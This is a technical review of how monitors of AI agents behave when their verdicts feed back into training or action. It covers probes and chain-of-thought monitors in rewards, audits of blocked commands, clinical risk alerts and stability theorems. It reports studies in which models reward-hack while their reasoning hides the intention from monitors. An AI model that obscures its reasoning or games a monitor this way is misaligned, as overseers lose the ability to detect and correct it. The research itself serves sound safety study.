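Here the risk score is just a number that makes y more or less likely. The update has no term for how the score would change if the same text came with different activations, so it does not directly push the policy towards activations that the probe scores incorrectly. It would if a developer computed gradients through the probe.

The policy stayed honest when the KL penalty and the detector penalty were both high enough. The detector penalty has to cancel the extra reward from cheating. If it is too low, cheating still earns more reward than honesty, even when the detector works perfectly. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving to the unusual outputs where the detector fails.

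The distinction also affects what a developer should do about a failing probe. Refitting it can repair drift, as it did for most of the probes Duan tested after model updates. But if the probe's score is part of the reward, training will put the same pressure on the refitted probe.

### A reasoning monitor in the reward

A model's chain of thought can contain plans that its answer does not reveal. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used the older GPT-4o to check a stronger model's reasoning on coding tasks for *reward hacking*, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended. GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

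The researchers then included the monitor's verdict in the reward. Moderate training against it produced policies that were more capable and hacked less. With further training, the policies still hacked at a significant rate, but their reasoning no longer revealed the intention. A developer who tracked only the monitor's alarms would have seen steady progress. Because the monitor stayed fixed, this experiment, like the lie-detector one, did not test training against a sequence of retrained monitors.

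Cundy and Gleave also obtained honest policies, which they suggest may be because an expensive reviewer checks whatever the detector flags, so the training signal is anchored by reliable labels. Baker and colleagues used reliable labels only to evaluate the result. In an earlier experiment, which Cundy and Gleave also describe, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by using a probe for it to pick the best of several answers. Choosing among answers that a policy has already written applies much less pressure than training the policy for thousands of steps.

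A penalty on a model's answers can also change its chain of thought, even when the monitor is not applied to the reasoning, because the same network writes both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites work by Drori and colleagues in which supervising only the output obscured the reasoning, and work by Hadida and colleagues in which this effect carried over to tasks not used in training.

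### Uninformative reasoning with no monitor in training

Yan and Hewitt removed the monitor from training altogether. They gave three open-weight reasoning models three tasks, each with a correct reward and a flawed one:

- In the length task, the prompt sets a word limit. The flawed reward pays for exceeding it.
- In the judging task, the model compares two responses that people liked equally. The flawed reward pays for preferring the one from Google's Gemini models.
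- In the coding task, the flawed reward pays for programs that pass some of the tests but not all.

For each task and model, they trained two policies on identical prompts, one with the correct reward and one with the flawed reward. A separate language model then read the prompt, the task's stated purpose and the policy's reasoning, and judged whether the policy was pursuing some other goal. This monitor did not influence the training and never changed, so training pressure to evade it cannot explain the results.

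Yan and Hewitt scored the monitor with a version of *g-mean²*. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, defines g-mean² as the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A perfect monitor scores 1, and flagging cases by coin toss scores about 0.25. Yan and Hewitt's version also allows for hacks that would have occurred under the correct reward. The table shows their results averaged over the three models.

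| Task | Hack rate, correct reward | Hack rate, flawed reward | Monitoring score, flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. If a policy hacks 87% of the time, the average with the flawed rewards, the monitor would flag about 16% of its outputs. Anyone who took the alarm rate for the hack rate would then underestimate hacking by a factor of more than five. In most cases the reasoning still addressed the task as stated, while the output did what was rewarded. A stronger monitor scored only 0.09 higher than a weaker one, and it found no additional hacks on the judging task.

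"Degrades" may be too strong a word for some of these results. The models hardly hacked before training, so their reasoning had little misconduct to reveal, and Yan and Hewitt describe monitorability as staying low while hacking increased. The results on the length and judging tasks are better read as a warning that a policy can learn a hack without ever writing about it. Training did degrade the reasoning in some runs of the coding task, where it shrank to a short phrase with no information in it.

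Yan and Hewitt repeated the length task without stating a limit, to test whether the hacks were missing from the reasoning because the prompt contradicted the reward. The average score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, although one of the three models became easier to monitor and the other two harder.

The remedy begins with a language model reading high- and low-reward outputs from the first training run and writing a short description of what the reward seems to favour. Training then restarts from the original model. Half of the answers are sampled with the description in the prompt, and the policy learns to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. With this method, the monitor flagged 85% of hacks instead of 18%. The policies still hacked 79% of the time, so the benefit is that the method exposes the flaw in the reward. The method also caused more false alarms about correctly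 trained models, mainly on the judging task.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by *mutual information* (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another). The objective needs no labels or monitor. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of, respectively, training against a monitor, compressed reasoning and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three, which suggests that damage from pressure can be at least partly reversible.

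But reasoning can contain enough information to produce a hack in a form that a monitor does not recognise. Yan and Hewitt took reasoning from policies trained on the flawed length reward and gave it to the original model, which had never learned the hack. Reasoning that was hard for the monitor to judge led the model to write almost as many overlong answers as reasoning that openly stated the goal.

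### Monitorability in frontier training runs

The experiments so far used flawed rewards chosen to produce misconduct. Results from ordinary training runs at large companies are more mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists three ways that reinforcement learning could make reasoning harder to monitor without any penalty on the reasoning itself. Length limits encourage the model to write less reasoning. Indirect pressure may steer the model away from reasoning that tends to lead to low-reward answers. Random noise in the updates may also cause drift.

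OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability in two of its frontier training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. The tests covered 24 environments and compared what a monitor could infer from the model's reasoning with what the model had done. OpenAI warned that two runs were not much evidence and that much larger runs might behave differently. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also reports gains during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, but finds that they depend on how difficult the training and test problems are.

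Model size also affects how easy a model is to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal levels of capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, using the smaller model takes more computing time and sometimes gives slightly worse performance, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

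OpenAI's more recent results are less encouraging. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models can solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains, since both abilities could undermine monitoring. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve their control over its contents. Both measures are imperfect proxies, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

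The system card for OpenAI's released model Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower scores on the company's standard tests than earlier models had. Because the comparison is between different models, it cannot show whether drift, size, data or some accidental pressure caused the decline.

### Keeping monitors out of the reward

Developers can remove the pressure by leaving monitors out of the reward, though this does not address drift. OpenAI, for example, has a policy of trying not to grade chains of thought. Its October 2026 account of how it detects misalignment has a section on "monitoring agents without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion", which treats the incentive as a design problem separate from monitor accuracy.

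Developers can leave monitors out of the reward and still run them during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of training runs among its main methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring of deployed models and adversarial audits. If developers fix training environments in response to the monitors' alarms, they can still create the slower selection that Korbak and colleagues describe.

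In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and it calls monitorability a core pillar of its own safety cases. A low alarm rate from a monitor that had served as a training target would be weak evidence in such a document, because successful training against the monitor would produce a low rate whether or not the policy had become safer.

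Anthropic's experience shows how easily the separation can fail by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while it trained Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after discovering the earlier error.

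## Measuring and recalibrating a monitor while it is in use

A developer measuring a gate's accuracy has to decide which commands to count. In the earlier example, an agent proposed 1,000 commands. The gate blocked 100, of which 60 would have done harm, and 18 of the 900 that ran did harm. Suppose the agent proposed 80 of those 900 only because the gate had blocked another command, and two of the 80 did harm.

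| Commands counted | Number | Harmful | Harm rate | Share of harmful commands that the gate allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that ran | 900 | 18 | 2.0% | 100% |
| All those proposed | 1,000 | 78 | 7.8% | 23% |
| Those the agent would have proposed without the gate | 920 | 76 | 8.3% | 21% |

The first row shows how much damage the agent does with the gate in place, but not how accurate the gate is, because it includes only commands the gate let through. The second row measures the gate's accuracy on the commands it receives. The third shows how many harmful commands the gate prevents, since without it the agent would have run 76 instead of 18. If the agent trained behind the gate, switching the gate off would not turn it into an agent that had trained without one.

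Only the first row comes straight from the log. The second requires someone to judge the blocked commands, and the third also requires the developer to know which proposals were reactions to refusals.

### Clinical risk alerts

TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis, predicts which patients will go into septic shock if they receive only standard care. Clinicians give antibiotics to many of the high-risk patients, so nobody finds out whether those patients would have gone into shock without the drugs. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) ask how a hospital could still notice such a model losing accuracy.

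The simplest check compares predictions with outcomes among the untreated patients, but the mix of untreated patients depends on how much clinicians trust the model. Suppose the model correctly gives 200 patients a 40% risk and 800 patients a 5% risk. If clinicians treat a quarter of the high-risk group, the model's average squared error among untreated patients is 0.078. If they trust the model more and treat three quarters, the error falls to 0.059 because fewer of the hard-to-predict patients are left, even though the model is no better than before. If clinicians then lost that trust, the error would rise again and the hospital would get a false alarm.

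Statisticians often correct for this by giving each untreated patient a weight of 1 divided by the probability of going untreated. The correction gets less stable as the model improves, because clinicians follow a good model more closely. If they treat 99% of high-risk patients, each untreated one counts as 100 patients. The hospital also has to know these probabilities, which change as clinicians' trust in the model changes.

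Feng, Gossmann and colleagues instead track the calibration curve, the actual rate of bad outcomes at each level of predicted risk. In the example, 40% of the untreated high-risk patients have a bad outcome, no matter how many high-risk patients clinicians treat. This works if, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. It can also work if the two are related, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose clinicians treat the sickest patients in the 40% group, so only 30% of the untreated ones have a bad outcome. If that figure later rises to 40% and the bias has not changed, the true risk has also risen by ten points.

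Their method adds up the deviations from the original calibration curve and raises an alarm when the total is larger than chance would explain. In simulations with low or medium trust, it detected a loss of calibration more often than the alternatives. When trust was high, the weighted method never detected the loss, even though the researchers had given it the true treatment probabilities. High trust also slowed their own method in simulations where calibration had worsened most for high-risk patients, whom clinicians were most likely to treat. Their method also depends on the bias staying constant. When the bias changed at the same time as the model's calibration, in a way that hid the change, the method's power fell by 30%.

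They also tried the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients, with a model that predicted nausea after anaesthesia. They began monitoring a fixed model in December 2019, and the method raised an alarm in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, so the alarm did not identify a cause. The method raised no alarm for a model that they kept retraining, and that model's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. But they monitored it only from October 2020, and 0.59 is not much better than chance.

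With a gate, a developer can use this method only to check calibration below the threshold, since nothing above it runs.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared three standards a hospital could use to monitor a model that predicts readmission: average accuracy, accuracy within chosen subgroups, and whether predictions were overconfident for any subgroup. Without correction, the model's warnings look less accurate than they are, because follow-up care prevents some readmissions. The researchers tested each standard with data from ordinary care and with data from randomised treatment.

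In their simulations, checking for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful of the methods that corrected for treatment. Uncorrected monitoring ranged from the fastest method to one of the slowest. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected outcomes under the treatment that clinicians rarely chose, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes under the usual treatment. This suggests that randomised data are most useful to a gate for commands it rarely allows.

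### Random audits

A hospital can also set aside a *hold-out set*, a group of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. Fybish and Susnjak note that hold-out sets allow unbiased retraining but are difficult to arrange for models that predict death or readmission. The equivalent for a gate would be to let some dangerous commands run. A safer option is to have reviewers judge a random sample of proposed commands, including those that did not run.

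Harm is more common among commands with high scores, so a developer might audit those more heavily and then correct for it with *inverse-probability weighting*. Each audited command counts as 1 divided by its chance of an audit. Here is an example with 10,000 proposed commands, where the gate blocks the highest-scoring group:

| Score | Proposed | Chance of audit | Audited | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
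|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 900 | 10% | 90 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| High (blocked) | 100 | 50% | 50 | 30 | 2 | 60 |

The reviewers judged 40 of the 230 audited commands harmful, or 17%, but the weighted estimate is 250 harmful commands out of 10,000, or 2.5%. The gate allowed an estimated 190 of those 250, or about three quarters.

The weighting requires only that the probabilities are known and above zero, as Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out for randomised treatment, so it doesn't need a model of who gets treated or why. The estimate can still be very noisy, because one low-score command accounts for 100 of the 250. If there are 100 harmful commands in the low-score group, the audit has a 37% chance of finding none of them, and the estimate would then be about 150. The standard error is about 100. Auditing 172 low-score, 49 medium-score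 and 9 high-score commands would reduce it to about 80 with the same number of reviews, but would provide less information about the blocked commands.

An audit that finds no harm still gives an upper bound on the harm rate. If a fraction p of commands is harmful, the chance that 3,000 random ones include no harmful command is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. Finding no harm in 3,000 audited commands therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below about 0.1%. An agent that runs a million commands a day could still run up to about 1,000 harmful ones daily. The bound applies only to the group sampled, so an audit of commands that ran doesn't bound the harm rate among blocked ones. It also covers only harm that reviewers recognise, and if they recognise half of it, the bound rises to about 0.2%.

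### Judging a command that never ran

Reviewers can often judge a blocked command better than a doctor can judge what would have happened to an untreated patient. Sometimes they can do this without seeing the command run, as when an agent tries to delete a table from a production database that the user told it not to touch. In other cases, the developer can run the command in an isolated copy of the system and see what changes. This works if the copy includes everything the command would affect and any harm shows up quickly.

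The resulting label leaves out anything that happens outside the copy. An email sent from an isolated system reaches nobody, so the test can't show what the recipient would have done. The label also leaves out what the agent would have done next. After deleting some files, the agent might have restored them from a backup or deleted the backup too. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by running whole episodes with and without their shield, which was possible because their robot was simulated. Other harm depends on facts that nobody recorded, such as whether a colleague still needed a file.

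A developer can estimate how often such labels are wrong by having reviewers also label commands that did run, before they see the consequences, and then comparing the labels with what happened. But commands that ran have lower scores than blocked ones, so the labels might be less accurate for blocked commands.

### Estimating the feedback coefficient

An accurate harm rate does not show how much the monitor's own warnings changed it. Hardt gives a way to work this out from three successive monitors, using the linear model behind the stable-signal theorem. In that model, each new prediction is (s + b × current prediction)/(1 + δ). Subtracting one round's equation from the next removes s, which leaves

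b = (1 + δ) × (third prediction − second)/(second prediction − first)

Suppose the successive risk estimates for one kind of command are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, with no regularisation. Then b = 0.1/(−0.2) = −0.5, so each extra point of predicted risk prevents half a point of harm. The stable signal is the second prediction minus b times the first, or 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Dividing this by 1 − b gives the stable prediction, 0.4/1.5 ≈ 0.267, without further retraining.

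The formula assumes unlimited data, and sampling errors matter more as retraining settles down. If the third estimate were 0.32 instead of 0.3, b would be −0.6, close to the correct value of −0.5. But the next estimates are 0.25, 0.275 and 0.2625. If the last of these were 0.02 too high, b would be +0.3, and the developer would conclude that warnings cause harm.

Drift is a more serious problem, because the subtraction removes s only if s and b stay the same in both rounds. Suppose that b is still −0.5 but the underlying danger rises from 0.4 to 0.5 before the second retraining. The predictions are then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the formula gives b = −1. The developer would expect the predictions to alternate forever with retraining, although they would settle. Hardt shows that when s and b can both change, one sequence of monitors isn't enough to separate the feedback from the drift without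 further assumptions. A policy that is still training will usually cause this kind of drift, and so will reviewers who start to ignore warnings.

Comparing different warnings during the same period avoids the problem, because drift affects both groups. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before anyone deploys a model, then testing whether the outcomes differ. If harm occurs at rate p₀ with one prediction and p₁ with the other, the number of cases they need in each group is

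N = 3.84 × (2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²)/(2(p₀ − p₁)²)

where 3.84 is the cutoff for a standard test at the 5% significance level. In the example above, a predicted risk of 0 would lead to harm 40% of the time and a predicted risk of 0.4 would lead to harm 20% of the time. The formula gives about 40 cases per group. If the rates were 0.4% and 0.2%, it would give about 5,700. Even these numbers are optimistic, because at this sample size the expected result falls right at the cutoff, so the test would detect the effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about twice as many cases.

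Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with a given number of cases. In their simulations, even 10,000 cases per group were too few to detect an effect when the two rates were nearly equal. They assume that predictions have the same effect on every kind of case. If warnings prevented harm from deletions but caused harm from downloads, the two effects could cancel out and the test might detect neither.

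Issuing warnings at random may be unacceptable when the harm is serious. *Regression discontinuity* designs instead compare cases just below a threshold with cases just above it, which should be similar apart from the intervention. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models and thresholds that change during use. Patients with a 12% risk might be treated while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%, so these two groups can also be compared. The analysis must account for the effect of earlier patients' outcomes on later patients' treatment. Because the design needs outcomes from both sides of the threshold, it is better suited to AI monitors that prompt a review than to those that act as gates.

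### Recalibrating in rounds

When a developer measures a monitor's errors and corrects them, the correction changes the data again. Binny and Dixit (2025) studied this in *Who Moved My Distribution?* using simulated vehicles that predict one another's movements. Each vehicle keeps a safety margin based on how wrong its predictions have been. A wider margin makes it drive differently, so the other vehicles respond differently and that margin may no longer be right.

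Binny and Dixit set the margin with *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to choose a bound that a new error should exceed at most a fraction ε of the time. With 250 recorded trajectories and ε = 10%, the bound is the 226th-smallest error. The vehicles then drive with this margin, and Binny and Dixit calculate a new bound from the new trajectories. They move the margin 80% or 90% of the way towards the new bound and repeat the process until the margin barely changes.

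Their convergence condition has the same structure as the contraction theorem of Perdomo and colleagues:

(change in behaviour per unit of margin) × (change in margin per unit of behaviour) < 1

Binny and Dixit argue that the second factor is at most 1 under mild assumptions. The first factor should be limited if vehicles respond smoothly, without abrupt switches. They measure neither factor in their simulations.

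| | Success, two vehicles | Success, three vehicles | Errors outside the margin, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 57.0% | 24.5% | – |
| Calibrated once | 90.5% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Recalibrated each round | 96.5% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Recalibrated, predictor also retrained | 97.0% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

The paper's reported improvement of up to 9.6% is the relative increase from 88.5% to 97.0%, which came from the version that also retrained the predictor. With three vehicles, recalibration alone brought the errors close to the 10% target but did not increase success. It met the stopping rule after four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit let it continue, the margins began to change again, so the fixed point was unstable.

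Moving only part of the way to each new value can still be useful when warnings prevent harm. In the earlier example with s = 0.4 and b = −1.2, ordinary retraining never settled. If the developer moves halfway each time, the predictions go from 0.4 to 0.2, then to 0.18, and settle at 0.182. This prediction is accurate, unlike the one the penalty produced. Partial steps do not help when b is above 1, because every step moves away from the stable point.

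The vehicles' records included the outcome of every prediction, which a gate's log does not. Even so, Binny and Dixit's safety guarantee applies only once the margin and the behaviour have settled. A developer may want a guarantee for the earlier rounds too.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, provide one by starting with a threshold strict enough to prevent all harm and loosening it in steps. They allow a step only if

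estimated harm + margin for sampling error + r × size of the step ≤ harm limit

The estimate comes from data collected under the current threshold, so the last term on the left allows for the change in behaviour that the step will cause. Suppose the limit is 2%, the sampling margin is 0.5 percentage points and r is 0.1. A step of 0.05 with an estimated harm of 0.8% gives a total of 1.8%, so the developer can take it. A step of 0.1 with an estimated harm of 1% gives 2.5%, which is over the limit.

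With high probability, harm stays within the limit at every step. This guarantee holds only if r is larger than the true sensitivity of the data to the threshold, which the developer usually has to judge from knowledge of the system. Before trying a looser threshold, the developer also has to estimate how much harm it would allow. For a gate, this requires reliable labels for commands that the current threshold blocks.

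### Limiting the harm that an intervention causes

A gate can also do harm by blocking something that would have gone well, as Cui and colleagues' shield sometimes did. They could count these cases because they ran every episode both with and without the shield. A developer normally sees only one of the two outcomes, but *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) shows how to limit this kind of harm even then.

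Suppose agents complete 90% of tasks without an intervention and 95% with it. The intervention might rescue 5% of tasks and spoil none, or rescue 10% and spoil 5%. It cannot spoil more than 5%, because only 5% fail when it is used. In general, the share of tasks it spoils is at most the failure rate with the intervention or the success rate without it, whichever is smaller.

Jin and Egami begin with a randomised experiment. A past case might have been harmed if it received the intervention and failed, or if it went without and succeeded. Their method selects a calibration set from the experiment, using whichever group gives the tighter bound for each kind of case. For a new case, it then calculates

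p = (1 + possibly harmed calibration cases that looked at least as suitable)/(1 + all calibration cases)

and intervenes only if p is at most α. With 199 calibration cases, of which 12 were possibly harmed and looked at least as suitable, p is 13/200, or 6.5%. The method would intervene if α were 10%, but not if it were 5%.

A new case then has a probability of at most α of receiving the intervention and being worse off for it, even if the models rank the cases poorly. In simulations with α = 10%, the method stayed within the limit while three alternatives far exceeded it. But the limit is a share of all cases, so if the method intervenes in only 20% of them, a 10% limit would allow half of those interventions to do harm.

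The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the experiment. If an agent learns from being blocked and starts to propose different commands, the old calibration cases no longer represent the new ones. The developer would then need a new randomised experiment or a way to correct for the change in the mix of commands.

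## Which stability results carry over to capable agents

Most of the stability theorems assume limits on how the monitored population reacts. Perdomo and colleagues had people such as borrowers in mind, and a borrower who wants a better credit score can change only a few things. A capable agent is a policy that is good at finding whatever earns reward and can carry information from one task to the next, so it can react in more ways. It may react sharply to a small change in the monitor, react to monitors that the developer has already replaced, or adapt faster than the developer retrains. The monitor may also be capable enough to affect the outcomes it predicts. These possibilities break different assumptions, so a developer has to check separately whether each theorem applies.

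### How sharply a trained policy reacts

The contraction theorem requires the sensitivity ε to be small. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, one can calculate an upper limit on it. Suppose training finds the policy that maximises

average reward − κ × KL divergence from the reference model

This policy has an exact formula. If r(y) is the reward for output y, then

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/κ)/Z

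where π_ref is the reference model and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/κ − log Z

If the developer retrains the monitor and no output's reward changes by more than d, the term r(y)/κ changes by at most d/κ. Z is the average of exp(r/κ) over the reference model's outputs, and each value in that average changes by a factor of at most e^(d/κ), so log Z also changes by at most d/κ. The log-probability of any output therefore changes by at most 2d/κ.

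The earlier pair of answers, with scores of 1.01 and 1.00, shows how much κ matters. Suppose these are the only two answers, the reference model writes them equally often, and retraining swaps their scores, so d is 0.01.

| KL coefficient κ | Share of the first answer before the swap | Share after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

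Without any penalty, the share would drop from 100% to 0%. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a similar result for policies that take many steps. A bonus for randomness gives a unique best policy that changes smoothly with the reward, and the paper proposes it as a remedy for sudden jumps.

The two-answer example is the worst case. In general, the share of probability that moves is at most d/(2κ). To turn this into a limit on ε, suppose that a change of one unit in the monitor's parameters changes any score by at most K, and that no two outputs are more than a distance M apart. With λ as the weight of the score in the reward,

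ε ≤ λKM/(2κ)

The condition εβ/γ < 1 then holds whenever κ is above λKMβ/(2γ). So a developer can make retraining settle by raising κ, lowering λ or regularising the monitor more strongly. But the KL penalty applies to the whole reward, including the part for doing the task. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy's reaction smooth also keeps the policy close to the reference model, so the policy may learn little from training.

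The formula describes a perfectly optimised policy. Stopping training early usually moves the policy less, which is one reason a weakly trained policy can look stable. Better training methods bring the policy closer to the optimum, where it reacts more sharply.

Long tasks also raise the limit. If the monitor scores each of 100 actions and every score changes by 0.01, the total reward can change by 1. With κ = 0.1, the log-probability of an action can then change by as much as 20, compared with 0.2 for a single scored output.

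A gate is worse, because an arbitrarily small change in the monitor can move a command's score across τ. The reward for a task that depends on that command then drops from its full value to zero. The KL penalty limits the size of the resulting jump in behaviour but cannot make it shrink with the change in the monitor, so ε has no finite bound for that command.

### Agents that remember earlier monitors

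The distribution map D(θ) depends only on the monitor now in use, but an agent that keeps notes between sessions may still avoid a command because last month's monitor blocked it. Ordinary training also creates memory, because the policy's parameters retain what it learned under earlier monitors unless the developer restarts from an old copy.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace D(θ) with a *transition map*:

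new data = Tr(old data, current monitor)

The results assume that if two cases start with different data and different monitors, their new data differ by at most ε times the sum of those two differences. If ε is below 1, the data eventually settle under any monitor that the developer leaves in place; otherwise, they may keep changing. A *stable pair* replaces the stable monitor in this theory. It consists of a monitor and data that no longer change under it, where the monitor is the best fit to those data.

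Repeated retraining converges to a stable pair if

ε × (1 + β/γ) < 1

When β equals γ, ε has to be below ½ for retraining to converge, whereas without memory it only has to be below 1. A counterexample shows that the stricter condition is necessary. The outcome is 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × θ, and retraining sets θ to the latest outcome. With ε = 0.6, each new prediction is 1 plus 1.2 times the last, so the predictions run 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing without limit. Without the ε × (previous outcome) term, the same ε would lead to a stable prediction of 2.5.

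A developer could try waiting until the data settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues call this *delayed retraining* and prove that it converges under similar conditions. It doesn't help with the counterexample, because memory amplifies the reaction over time and the settled data move by up to ε/(1 − ε) per unit of change in the monitor. With ε = 0.6 that is 1.5, which is too much for the contraction theorem. Requiring ε/(1 − ε) × β/γ < 1 is the same as requiring ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. Waiting can still reduce the number of retraining runs. In a simulation with the credit records that Perdomo and colleagues used, three groups of applicants reacted to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. Delayed retraining settled in fewer runs at the two weaker of the three reaction strengths tested, but took more time at every strength.

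Memory can also make retraining more stable. The three groups reacted late, but the lag alone did not tighten the condition on ε. When warnings prevent harm, slow adaptation may stop an oscillation. In the earlier example with s = 0.4 and b = −1.2, retraining never settled. Suppose instead that the harm rate moves only a tenth of the way to its new level in each round, a pattern that Brown and colleagues call geometric decay. Starting from 0.4, the predictions go to 0.36, 0.324 and 0.293 and eventually settle at 0.182, where they are accurate. An agent that adapts gradually may therefore be easier to monitor than one that reacts at once, even though the original theorem covers neither.

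Memory also loosens the bound on how far a stable monitor can be from the optimal one. Brown and colleagues define the optimal monitor by its loss after the data have settled, and they bound its distance from a stable monitor by 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)). This is twice the bound without memory when ε is 0.5, and ten times when ε is 0.9. Their definition assumes that the developer keeps a single monitor forever. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, choosing a monitor when each choice affects later data is a reinforcement-learning problem, although specialised methods can solve it more efficiently because the developer sees samples of the current data in every round.

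Brown and colleagues concede that nobody has a clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. Such a map also requires the old data to contain everything about the past that affects how agents will react, which may not hold for capable agents. Two agents may behave identically today and still react differently to the next monitor because one has notes about a previous one. No function of the observed behaviour can then predict both reactions.

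Farina and Perdomo remove this requirement. Their no-regret results hold even when the data depend in any way on the whole history of monitors, and they avoid the PPAD-hardness of finding a single stable monitor. A no-regret algorithm produces a *performatively stable sequence* of monitors. As with the mixtures, the sequence's expected average loss exceeds that of the best fixed monitor on the same data by at most regret/T.

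This result holds for an agent with any kind of memory, but it is a much weaker guarantee than stability usually provides. The sequence records which monitors the developer deployed, and deploying the same monitors again might produce different data.

The guarantee also allows long periods of failure. Suppose an agent's commands are all harmless for 1,000 rounds and all harmful for the next 1,000. A monitor that predicts the average of all past outcomes has an average squared error of about 0.25 over the 2,000 rounds. The best fixed prediction, 50%, has the same error, so the guarantee holds. But after 100 harmful rounds, the monitor still predicts a risk of only 9%. A monitor fitted to recent data would raise its estimate much sooner, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the slower one.

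### Whether the monitor or the agent leads

When two parties adapt to each other, which one leads depends on how often each updates, as Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* In their example, if a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can adapt fully to it, so the filter leads and the spammers follow. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because they care about how many emails get through after the filter has reacted.

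If the classifier and the people it judges adapt at sufficiently different speeds, they approach an equilibrium that depends on which side is slower. A slow classifier that tests different settings can find the one with the lowest loss after people have adapted, which is the performatively optimal model. When the classifier is fast, it fits the latest data, and people gradually find the behaviour that works best for them given that the classifier will refit to it.

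Surprisingly, both sides can be better off when the classifier follows. Zrnic and colleagues prove this for a linear model in which people can shift their features by up to a distance B to raise their predicted outcome. Here are the results for B = 2, with the true effect of the features set to 1:

| | Classifier leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's extra loss | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| People's gain in predicted outcome | 0.40 | 0.50 |

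When the classifier leads, people shift by the full 2 units, so the classifier has to put little weight on the features from the start. When people lead, they shift by only 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the classifier put so much less weight on the features that people's predicted outcome would fall. If B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference. The same pattern appeared with logistic regression, and in some simulations both sides did clearly better when people led.

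For an AI agent, which side leads can depend on the timescale. Within a session the monitor leads, because the agent can try another command seconds after a refusal, long before the monitor is retrained. But if the developer retrains the monitor every night and releases a new agent every three months, the agent's training leads. The agent doesn't have to plan for this, because the theorem requires only that the slower side does well in hindsight over many rounds. That could happen if developers keep the agent versions that score best against an up-to-date monitor. The parameter-steering term in reward-model training builds the same advantage directly into the policy's updates.

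Leading is also difficult for a developer. Zrnic and colleagues analyse a method that tries slightly different classifiers and compares their losses. Its average excess loss shrinks in proportion to √d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of parameters and T is the number of deployments, so halving the excess takes 16 times as many deployments. This might be feasible for a threshold and a scaling factor, but not for all the parameters of a neural network. The proof also assumes that the loss after people adapt is convex.

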